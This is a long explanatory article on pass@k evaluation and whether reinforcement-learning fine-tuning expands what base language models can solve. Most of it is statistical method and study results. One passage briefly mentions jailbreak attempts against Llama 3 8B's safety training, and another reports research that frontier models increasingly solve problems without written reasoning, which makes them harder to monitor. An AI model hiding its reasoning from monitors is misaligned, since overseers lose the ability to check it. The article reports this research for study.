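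Pass@k depends on a set of problems and a way to check answers. The graded measure in *The Coverage Principle* instead compares the model with a target distribution of good responses. Let π(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x under the target, and π̂(y|x) its probability under the model. The coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N],

where x comes from a fixed distribution of prompts and y from the target. It is the share of the target's responses that the model is at least N times less likely to produce, so lower values are better. Suppose the target gives two responses to a prompt with a probability of 0.5 each, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.001. The ratios are 2 and 500. The profile is therefore 0.5 at N = 10 and zero at N = 1,000.

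If the target is the model's own responses with the incorrect ones removed, the profile gives the distribution of p across problems, which an averaged pass@k curve obscures. Removing the incorrect responses multiplies the probability of each correct one by 1/p, so the ratio is 1/p for every remaining response to that problem. Cov_N is then the share of problems whose success probability is at most 1/N.

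The paper proves that good coverage is sufficient for best-of-N if the selector picks the response with the highest true reward. With at least 2M log(1/ε) samples and Cov_M at most one half, the expected reward of the selected response is at most Cov_M + ε below the target's. For example, if Cov₁₀₀ is 5%, about 920 samples are enough to come within 6 percentage points of the target's success rate. The required number of samples grows in proportion to M because a response that is M times rarer under the model takes about M times as many draws to find.

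Good coverage is necessary in a weaker sense. For any model, target and N, the paper constructs a reward for which best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov₂ₙ. This reward accepts only responses that the target produces at least 2N times as often as the model does, so best-of-N succeeds at most half as often as the target. Best-of-N may do better under other rewards. If the target writes every proof in French and the model writes in English, coverage is very poor, but a checker that ignores the language will still accept the model's proofs. Poor coverage of one target therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill.

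Developers usually judge pretraining by cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to real text. For a fixed data distribution π, cross-entropy differs only by a constant from the KL divergence between π and the model's distribution π̂. The KL divergence averages log(π/π̂), whereas the coverage profile describes how often π/π̂ is very large. A model can do well on either measure and poorly on the other. For example, if a model covers 99.9% of the data but gives zero probability to a response that makes up the other 0.1%, the KL divergence is infinite.

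*The Coverage Principle* shows the opposite problem in an experiment with small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. In the training data, 90% of the graphs followed one rule for choosing the path, and 10% followed the opposite rule. The models could not learn to tell the two kinds of graph apart. During training, the KL divergence kept falling, but coverage first improved and then got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did.

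A simplified calculation shows why. If the model cannot tell which rule applies, it minimizes cross-entropy by following the common rule 90% of the time. With five samples, it then solves nearly all of the common graphs but only 41% of the rare ones, or 94% overall. A model that follows each rule half the time has worse cross-entropy but solves 97% of the graphs. A base model with better cross-entropy can thus have a lower ceiling as measured by pass@k.

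The coverage profile has a serious drawback as a practical definition of having a skill. The paper points out that nobody can estimate it in general, because the probabilities under the data distribution are unknown. Distillation is an exception, since the teacher model's probabilities are available.

### How pass@k grows at very large k

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. The much smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of competition mathematics problems, although some of its correct answers may be lucky guesses. All eight Pythia models failed on every programming problem even with 10,000 samples, which by the rule of three puts p below about 0.0003 for each model on each problem. Brown and colleagues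 suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

They found that many of the curves fit the formula pass@k ≈ exp(a·kᵇ), where a and b are constants for a given model and benchmark. Within a model family, the curves also had similar shapes when plotted against the logarithm of k and differed mainly by a horizontal shift, so a larger model performed much like a smaller one given more samples by a roughly constant factor. This complicates the common argument for the ceiling that fine-tuning has taught a model nothing if the base model can match its results with more samples. By the same reasoning, pretraining a larger model would often teach it nothing that a smaller one hadn't learned.

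The fitted formula is a power law in the logarithm of pass@k, which is surprising because the failure rate on any single problem, (1 − p)ᵏ, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, trace the power law to the mix of problems. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1).

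Taking ten times as many samples then leaves about a tenth as many failures. The easier problems are solved quickly, so the remaining failures come from problems with smaller and smaller p. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. They also prove the converse under mild conditions.

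One exception is Llama 3 8B. When other researchers repeatedly tried to get it past its safety training, the attacks' failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attacks succeeded on every prompt within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the decline. Where a power law does hold, the curve has no point at which the model's abilities run out, and its shape gives no reason to prefer one k over another.

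Other researchers try to predict pass@k without drawing k samples. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticize the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms of k and pass@k. The fitted points all come from the same samples, so their errors are not independent, and a power law may appear only beyond the observed range. They instead assume that p follows a beta distribution across problems, a flexible two-parameter distribution over values between 0 and 1. They fit the parameters to the number of successes on each problem and then average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution. They also draw more samples for the hardest problems, because at large k it hardly matters whether an easy problem has a p of 0.25 or 0.75. With 10,000 samples in total, their predictions were much closer than those of earlier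 methods to the values measured with 10,000 samples per problem.

Tironi and colleagues extend this approach to mixtures of up to four beta distributions and add confidence intervals. They recommend the direct estimator when n is at least k, and the fitted mixture only when n is smaller. They tested the intervals on 20 models and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with five attempts per problem and k = 60. For every model, the 95% interval contained the value measured from 80 attempts, but the intervals were 25 to 30 percentage points wide, which is too wide to settle most disputes about whether a fine-tuned model has exceeded its base model.

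Extrapolation to larger k is least reliable for problems the model has never solved, which matter most to a ceiling claim. If a model fails all 100 attempts at each of ten problems, a beta distribution assigns the problems a range of small success probabilities and predicts that the model will solve more and more of them as k grows. But the data would fit just as well if the success probability per sample were 10⁻¹² for all ten, in which case even a billion samples per problem would almost certainly solve none. The prediction for these problems therefore depends on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero.

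### Temperature, prompt and length limit

Pass@k depends on the settings because p does. At a temperature near zero, every sample is the same and pass@k equals pass@1. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, which helps only if there are several. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a model with 679 million parameters was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens with logits 2 and 0, and the token with the higher logit is correct on half of the problems and the other token is correct on the rest. Pass@1 is then 50% at any temperature. But pass@10 rises from about 58% at T = 0.5 to 98% at T = 2, because the model samples the less likely token more often. In long answers, a high temperature also introduces errors elsewhere in the text. Yue and colleagues report that their base model did worse above a temperature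 of 1.0, where its text became less coherent, and they used 0.6 in their main experiments.

The prompt can change the required k by a large factor. Without solved examples in the prompt, the base models Yue and colleagues tested often gave badly formatted or nonsensical responses. Suppose that only 5% of a model's outputs attempt the problem and 20% of those attempts succeed, so p is 1%. The model then needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of at least one success. If a better prompt makes every output an attempt, p rises to 20% and 14 samples are enough. A large k may therefore be partly due to a poor prompt.

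Success within k samples also depends on the maximum response length, which Yue and colleagues set at 16,384 tokens in their mathematics experiments. A solution longer than the limit has a probability of zero, however large k is, so fine-tuning that teaches a model to write shorter solutions can raise pass@k without improving the reasoning behind them.

### From one sample to infinitely many

At k = 1, the ceiling claim is false. If a base model solves a problem 10% of the time and a fine-tuned version solves it 90% of the time, then with one sample each, usually only the fine-tuned version will count as having the skill. Such gains are routine, and nobody who defends a ceiling denies them. In one of Yue and colleagues' RLVR runs, pass@1 on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 34.5% to 74.4%.

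As k grows without limit, the chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, approaches zero for every p above zero. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every sequence a nonzero probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples, so the definition becomes as uninformative as one based on strict support.

For any finite set of problems, the ceiling claim therefore becomes true once k is large enough. If the base model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving the hardest problem on each sample, it has an even chance of solving it after about 700,000 samples. A researcher who chooses k after seeing the results can always make the claim true by raising k, and can usually make it false by lowering k.

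## How much success at large k is guessing?

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples ends in the right answer, even if the model merely guessed it. On the AIME, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random is right 0.1% of the time, so its chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. It would "solve" about 19 of the 30 problems in AIME24. For comparison, Yue and colleagues list 23 of them as solvable for the base model Qwen2.5-7B and 19 for a version trained with RLVR.

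These totals do not show that the models guessed. Uniform guessing produces about one correct answer in 1,024 samples of a problem, and five or more only 0.4% of the time. It explains almost none of the problems that a model answers correctly dozens of times, but it could explain many of those with only one or two correct samples. The dispute over the ceiling is largely about this second group.

Models also don't guess uniformly. A model that has narrowed the answer down to 100 numbers needs only about 300 guesses for a 95% chance of guessing it, while one that keeps making the same mistake may never succeed. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) tracks how the chance of reaching the right answer changes along a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In one Qwen2.5 solution to a competition problem, this chance stayed the same through almost the entire chain.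 The paper concludes that the model most likely guessed at the end, and that such guesses are usually wrong.

Guessing is much harder in programming, where a solution must give the right output on every unit test. If ten tests each expected a yes or a no, random outputs would pass them all on average once in 1,024 attempts. Most tests expect a particular number, list or text, so the chance is usually far smaller. A wrong program can still pass if the tests miss its errors. Yue and colleagues found that models without RLVR catch up at large k in programming too, so lucky answers probably don't fully explain the same pattern in mathematics.

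### Reading the solutions

Yue and colleagues also checked chains of thought by hand. They took the hardest problems that each model had solved, with a success rate above zero but below 5%, and read every chain that led to a correct answer. The table gives the number of problems with at least one valid chain:

| Benchmark | Base model | RLVR-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
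| AIME24 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

They left out a seventh AIME24 problem for the base model because its solution skipped steps and they could not decide whether it was valid.

The AIME24 check excluded problems that seemed easy to guess. Qwen2.5-7B was asked repeatedly for the answer alone, without reasoning, and a problem was dropped if the model was right occasionally but less than about 5% of the time. This left 18 of the 30 problems, and the pass@k curves on them looked much the same as before. The filter is better than assuming uniform guesses because it uses the model's own guesses as a baseline. However, a chain of thought can narrow the range of plausible answers without solving the problem, so a guess at the end of a chain may succeed more often than a guess without one.

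The GSM8K result is fairly strong evidence that the base model's rare successes are mostly genuine. If we treat the 25 problems as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the share with a valid chain runs from 80% to almost 100%. For AIME24, the intervals are 36% to almost 100% for the base model and 22% to 96% for the trained one, which are too wide to show which model reasons more soundly. The check does show that some rare successes are not guesses, since a single valid chain is enough to show that the model can solve that problem by reasoning.

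Readers can also disagree about what counts as valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues present one base-model solution as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of 900 residents own all four kinds of item. After two failed attempts, the model sets up the right equation but writes 1,924 instead of 2,024 for the sum, and 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model gets the correct answer, 73. The method is sound, so this is hardly a guess, but a strict examiner would reject the calculation.

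### Requiring sound reasoning as well as the right answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overrates base models because they often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires both the answer and the chain of thought to be correct. It uses the usual pass@k estimator, but c counts only the samples that meet both conditions. If 10 of 1,024 samples give the right answer and only 2 of those have sound reasoning, pass@128 is 74% and CoT-Pass@128 is 23%.

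Wen and colleagues used a language model to judge the chains: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They prompted it to look for calculation errors, logical errors, misunderstood concepts and missing steps, and then decide whether the reasoning was free of errors. The judge assessed each chain three times. They report results under three rules, which accept a chain if at least one, at least two or all three verdicts are favourable.

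They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, on five benchmarks. Under ordinary pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised its answers.

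The other three benchmarks do not show such a reversal. On Math-500 and AMC23, the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts, which left little room for improvement. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the trained model did no better than the base model. The evidence for the reversal therefore comes from one trained model and two sets of 30 problems.

Wen and colleagues explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose a sound chain of reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and a flawed one with a lower probability β. A sound chain's expected reward is then above average, so training makes sound chains more likely. For example, if α is 90%, β is 5%, and 2% of chains are sound, flawed chains produce 73% of the correct answers, but a sound chain is still 18 times as likely to be rewarded as a flawed one.

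A correct answer from the trained model doesn't prove sound reasoning either, because training also reinforces any flawed reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

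The judge's errors can distort CoT-Pass@K in both directions. If it wrongly accepts 5% of flawed chains, a problem with 20 correct but badly reasoned answers has a 64% chance of counting as solved. Requiring three favourable verdicts reduces this risk, but by less than three independent judges would, because the same model may repeat its mistake. The stricter rule also discards more sound chains. If the judge wrongly rejects 20% of sound chains and its errors are independent, only 51% of them will get three favourable verdicts. This hurts the base model most on hard problems, where it may have only one or two sound solutions.

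The criterion may also favour trained models because of how they write. Wen and colleagues report that RLVR tends to lengthen the chains of thought, and their judge counts missing steps as errors. A base model that skips a routine step could therefore fail even if its reasoning is as good as the trained model's. They confirmed the judge's verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems, but those case studies focus on flawed base-model solutions. Experts could measure this bias by reading random samples from both models without knowing which model wrote each one.

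Even with a perfect judge, CoT-Pass@K would depend on the number of samples, as pass@k does, so a gap at 1,024 samples may disappear at 100,000. The metric removes credit for lucky answers, so it tests a narrower ceiling claim. A trained model can refute that claim by soundly solving a problem for which the base model only ever guessed the answer.

### Requiring a minimum share of correct samples

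One can also exclude most guesses without reading any chains, by measuring how often the model solves each problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines Cover@τ as the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples is correct. If a model solves every problem in half of its samples, its pass@1 is 50% and its Cover@0.8 is zero. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others has the same pass@1, but its Cover@0.8 is 50%.

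Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ:

Pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ.

At k = 1, all values of τ have equal weight. At k = 1,024, 95% of the weight lies below τ = 0.003, so pass@1,024 depends almost entirely on whether the model succeeds at least a few times in a thousand. Guessing can also produce success rates in this range. One test, a set of probability problems, has only 30 different answers, and with 8,192 samples per problem, the untrained model solved every problem at least once.

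That model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through some post-training. Dragoi and colleagues trained it further with several RLVR methods on OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems, and tested it on problems that differed systematically from those in training. The averages over five tasks show how much depends on τ:

| Model | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
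|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| After GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| After KL-Cov, a variant meant to preserve exploration | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

On the probability task in this harder test, the untrained model did best at large k and at τ below 0.01, but its coverage had already fallen sharply at τ = 0.025. Dragoi and colleagues take this as a sign of limited reasoning. But a model that finds a long, valid proof once in a thousand attempts has not guessed it, even though it fails at any τ above 0.001. At τ = 0.8, as at k = 1, routine gains in reliability are enough to falsify the ceiling claim.

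A defensible τ must at least exceed the success rate of guessing. Suppose the model truly solves the problem in a fraction s of its samples and guesses in the rest, where each guess is right with probability g. Its success probability is then p = s + (1 − s)g, and solving for s gives

s = (p − g) / (1 − g).

If p is 0.3% and the model guesses uniformly among 1,000 answers, s is about 0.2%, so guesses account for a third of the model's successes. If its guesses are right 0.3% of the time instead, they account for all of its successes. The correction is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of g, and g depends on the model and the problem.

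### Correct answers from unwritten reasoning

Criteria based on the chain of thought assume that the written reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. This assumption can fail. In one solution that Wen and colleagues' judge rejected, for a problem about a distance inside a tetrahedron, Qwen2.5-32B writes down a wrong formula, mentions "calculating the values" without doing so, and gives the correct answer, 104. This could be luck, or the model could have memorised the answer from its training data. A stronger model could also have calculated it without writing down the steps.

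Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems this way, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the test managed problems of at most about 6 minutes.

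The ability to reason without a written chain of thought appears to depend heavily on pretraining. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that lower base-model perplexity, meaning better prediction of text, improves this ability, as do some architectural changes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning.

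Qwen2.5-32B is far weaker than these frontier models, so its success on a hard AIME problem is unlikely to come from unwritten calculation. A stronger base model might work out an answer internally but write a poor justification. A chain-based criterion would then underestimate its ability, and training that only improved the justification would appear to have taught it to solve the problem.

Evaluators can test for unwritten reasoning by preventing the model from writing any. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies this method to 14 models on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and restrictions on the output format. If a model gives the right AIME answer in 40% of such attempts, it is not guessing at random among the 1,000 possible answers. It could still have memorised the answer, so the evaluator should also change the numbers in the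 problem and check whether the model still answers correctly.

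## Do fine-tuned models solve problems that their base models cannot?

A ceiling claim is false if a fine-tuned model solves a problem that its base model cannot solve within the agreed limits. Most studies instead compare average pass@k, which combines gains and losses. Suppose a base model solves 70 of 100 problems within k samples. After fine-tuning, it solves five new problems but no longer solves eight of the original 70, for a total of 67. The average falls, even though each of the five new problems is a possible counterexample to the ceiling claim.

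### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues published the best-known comparison in April 2025. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, a public project that applied GRPO directly to base models. It trained them on two sets of school and competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models known for strong AIME24 results. Each trained model and its base model got the same prompt, without solved examples, and were sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a 95% nucleus cutoff.

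The fine-tuned models did better with one sample per problem. As the number of samples, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128, or about 24 of the benchmark's 272 problems. The AIME24 specialist models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also eventually fell behind.

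The curves looked similar in programming and visual reasoning, but in these areas Yue and colleagues started from models already trained with instruction tuning or distillation, because reinforcement learning directly from a base model tends to be unstable there. These comparisons measure what RLVR adds to earlier post-training, so they provide little evidence about a ceiling set by pretraining.

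The lists of solved problems are more informative than the curves. On AIME24, all 19 problems that the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved were among the 23 that the base model solved within 1,024 samples. In a block of about 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. The trained model failed on four problems that the starting model solved, and solved one that the starting model did not, number 430. Taken literally, problem 430 refutes the ceiling claim at this number of samples, but a difference on a single problem can easily arise by chance, and nobody reports having sampled the starting model on it again.

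### More training steps

In a controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and held back 821 for testing:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
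| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on held-out problems, so much of the later gain was specific to the training problems. Pass@256 fell on both sets, by 2 points on the training problems and 4.4 points on the held-out problems.

At k = 256, however, trained models sometimes still score higher than the base model. Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms, and all six trained models scored between 96.4% and 97.4% on MATH500, against 96.2% for the base model. The model trained with Reinforce++ also scored about half a percentage point higher than the base model on both sets of Omni-MATH problems. These differences amount to between one and about ten problems, so they may be noise, but the curves had not always crossed by 256 samples.

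Yue and colleagues define a sampling efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They report a gap of 42.6 to 43.9 points on the held-out problems, although the scores they list for the six algorithms give a range of 41.0 to 45.3. The gap measures how much a trained model would gain if it could solve on the first attempt everything the base model solves in 256. It is not evidence for the ceiling, because its definition assumes that pass@256 is the upper bound. With 1,024 samples from the base model, the same trained models would appear to have a larger gap.

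### ProRL and the meaning of "never"

Nvidia researchers reached the opposite conclusion a month later with ProRL, a recipe for longer reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. They reported that the trained model reliably solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. In their view, earlier studies had concentrated on fields such as mathematics, in which base models had already been trained extensively.

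ProRL starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Training includes a KL penalty, but ProRL periodically replaces the penalty's reference model with a newer checkpoint so that the model can keep moving further from its starting point. Other changes to GRPO help the model keep exploring different answers.

No evaluator can observe "never", only a run of failures of a certain length. Wu and colleagues, half of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the first ProRL model again with up to 16,384 samples per problem. They used Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated puzzles, and concentrated on tasks that the ProRL team had described as hard for the starting model. Each cell gives the starting model's score first and ProRL's second:

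| Task | One sample | Largest k | Score at largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% / 18% | 8,192 | 100% / 100% |
| Colouring a graph with 20 vertices | 0% / 88% | 4,096 | 90% / 100% |
| One-dimensional pattern puzzles | 1% / 4% | 2,048 | 57% / 68% |
| Planning moves of boxes (boxnet) | 2% / 10% | 16,384 | 35% / 49% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% / 28% | 1,024 | 40% / 30% |

On the dice problems, the starting model scored 0% with up to four samples, 2% with eight and 36% with 256. An evaluator who stopped at four would have reported that the model could never solve them. On the graph task, the starting model's score also rose, from near zero at four samples to 29% at 256 and 90% at 4,096.

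Formatting explains some of the earlier failures. Wu and colleagues found that the starting model often wrote answers in a form the checker rejected, such as a factorisation with exponents or a palindrome with spaces between its letters. ProRL was trained on Reasoning Gym and generally used the expected form. Wu and colleagues therefore clarified the prompts and made the checker accept equivalent answers before comparing the models.

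Boxnet is the best candidate for a real expansion of capability. ProRL's lead over the starting model grew from about 7 points with one sample to 11 with 1,024 and 15 with 16,384. This contradicts a ceiling defined by success within 16,384 samples, which is far more than most studies allow. Wu and colleagues suggest that training made the model better at combining steps it could already carry out some of the time, or at writing its plans in the required format. If the second explanation is right, little of the gain would come from new reasoning.

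When the starting model overtakes ProRL at large k on the leg-counting task, its lead may reflect more varied guessing as well as a broader ability to count legs. The number of legs is a whole number, so a model that makes 1,024 varied guesses has a fair chance of hitting it. ProRL's score hardly moved after the second sample, which suggests that it kept repeating the same answers, right or wrong.

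### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues also counted the changes across thousands of questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual knowledge:

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
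| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |
| OVR-7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples for most mathematics questions and 1,024 or 2,048 for most others, but only 256 for OLMo. Every model lost more questions than it gained. Chance could explain the imbalance for the last three models in the table, since a fair coin could easily produce a split of 16 to 23 or 83 to 104, but it is not a plausible explanation for the two ProRL models and Skywork-OR1.

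The gains are harder to interpret than the net losses. The first version of ProRL solved 36 of the 841 questions that its starting model had failed, or about 4%. Some of these gains may be due to chance, so an evaluator would have to sample the starting model again on all 36 questions to tell which gains are new skills. The table is strong evidence that RLVR can make a model lose solutions, but the gains it lists are only possible counterexamples to the ceiling claim.

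Nearly all the starting models in this table had already been through other post-training, often distillation from a stronger model. If a starting model was already above its pretraining ceiling, a fine-tuned version that stayed within the starting model's limits would still be above that ceiling.

### Why training loses rare solutions

At large k, training can raise pass@k only slightly on a problem that the base model sometimes solves, but it can lower it a lot. Zhou illustrates this with a model that has one correct and one incorrect way of answering, and chooses the correct way with probability p. If training makes the model always choose the correct way, its pass@k rises by (1 − p)ᵏ. If training makes it always choose the incorrect way, its pass@k falls by 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 2% and k = 256, the possible gain is 0.6 points and the possible loss is 99.4. At k = 1, the possible gain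 is 98 points and the possible loss is 2. The same training run can therefore appear to clearly improve the model when measured at k = 1 and clearly damage it when measured at k = 256.

When a model rarely solves a problem, most groups of eight samples contain no correct answer to it. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same weights and make the model's answers more uniform, so the rare solution may become even rarer before training has sampled it often enough to reinforce it.

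Zhou tests a simple remedy on Qwen2.5-7B. Problems that the base model solves at least once in eight samples get ordinary GRPO updates. For the rest, the update only penalizes departures from the base model. Averaged over three runs, the modified version reached a pass@1 of 29.0% and a pass@256 of 73.0%, compared with 25.1% and 68.3% for ordinary GRPO. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%.

These numbers need independent confirmation. The scores for the base model and one GRPO run exactly match those that Yue and colleagues published for both benchmarks, at k = 1 and k = 256, although the two papers describe different training runs. Zhou also reports that GRPO lost 654 problems from the boundary group but only 201 from all groups together, which is impossible if both counts refer to the same set of problems.

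Even if the numbers are right, a rise in pass@256 from 69.1% to 73.0% does not by itself refute the ceiling claim. If a base model solves a problem in 0.4% of samples, its pass@256 on that problem is already 64%, so training can add up to 36 points there without making any new problem solvable. Average pass@k can also fall even when training makes several new problems solvable.

Researchers often blame the losses on falling entropy, a measure of how varied a model's outputs are. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better, so lower entropy explains only part of the loss. A higher temperature spreads probability over many tokens, most of them unrelated to the lost solution.

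Wu and colleagues found that training can make a model's wording more varied while making its final answers less varied. After ProRL training, the average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, equivalent to a drop from about 3.7 equally likely answers to about 1.9.

More exploration during training seems to help. When Yue and colleagues increased the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved, although the base model still overtook the trained one and the run was shorter than the others. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Keeping a model close to its base therefore does not guarantee that it keeps the base model's rare solutions.

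### The theorem that every gain has a price

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that such losses are unavoidable under certain assumptions. In this mathematical model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies, which it shares across all problems. It picks strategy j with probability wⱼ, and the strategy solves problem x with probability qₓⱼ. The success probability for the problem is then

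pₓ = Σⱼ wⱼ qₓⱼ.

Let fⱼ be the average success rate of strategy j over all problems. Training for a time τ multiplies each wⱼ by exp(τfⱼ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so strategies that succeed more often gradually replace the rest.

The main theorem assumes that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Since the strategies' probabilities add up to 1, making one strategy more likely makes at least one other less likely, and the model then solves the problems that require that other strategy less often. Every gain in pass@1 therefore lowers the chance of solving at least one problem. To prove that the pass@k curves must also cross, Liu further assumes that only strategies with below-average success rates can solve the hardest problems.

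For example, suppose that strategy A always solves 90% of the problems and strategy B always solves the other 10%. A base model that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% has a pass@1 of 58% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training raises A's share to 99%, pass@1 increases to 89.2%, but pass@10 falls to 91.0%.

Liu shows that the conclusion fails if one strategy is at least as good as every other on every problem, because the model can then concentrate on it without losing anything. Even if each strategy is the best on some problems, the conclusion can fail, because a strategy that does almost as well on every problem can replace the more specialized ones without loss. It is unknown whether real language models have strategies that meet the theorem's conditions, and Liu trains no models to test this. The paper's only check on real data applies the theory to the averages in Zhou, where GRPO leads the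 base model by 14.9 points at k = 1 but trails it by 0.8 points at k = 256.

The strongest assumption is that the success rates qₓⱼ never change. Under this assumption, training can make the model use a strategy more often, but it cannot improve how well the model carries out that strategy or give it a new one. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" therefore partly restates the assumption.

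The theorem also concerns losses, whereas a ceiling claim is about gains. Suppose the base model uses its best strategy once in a million samples, and some problems can be solved only with that strategy. In Liu's own model, training can raise the strategy's probability to nearly 1. The trained model then solves these problems on its first attempt, while the base model would almost certainly fail in all of 1,024 attempts. The theorem is therefore compatible with trained models far exceeding any ceiling defined by a practical number of samples.

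### Training at the edge of competence

Whether RLVR expands the set of problems a model can solve at large k seems to depend on what the base model already knows and what the training problems demand. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, studied this in a controlled setting where they knew what the pretraining data covered. Outsiders usually don't know this for commercial or open-weight models, so they have to guess whether a failure comes from missing training or an unlucky prompt.

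In one study, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only under two conditions. Pretraining had to have left the task without heavy coverage, because otherwise the base model already solved nearly everything within 128 samples. The training problems also had to lie at the "edge of competence", where the model fails often but not always. Training on such problems brought clear gains on tasks outside the pretraining distribution, where the base model failed.

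Problems must be of suitable difficulty because a model trained with GRPO learns from a problem only if its group of sampled answers contains both correct and incorrect ones. If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of eight contains both with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% at p = 0.5, but only 8% at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, so the model learns almost nothing from the computation used on problems that are too easy or too hard for it.

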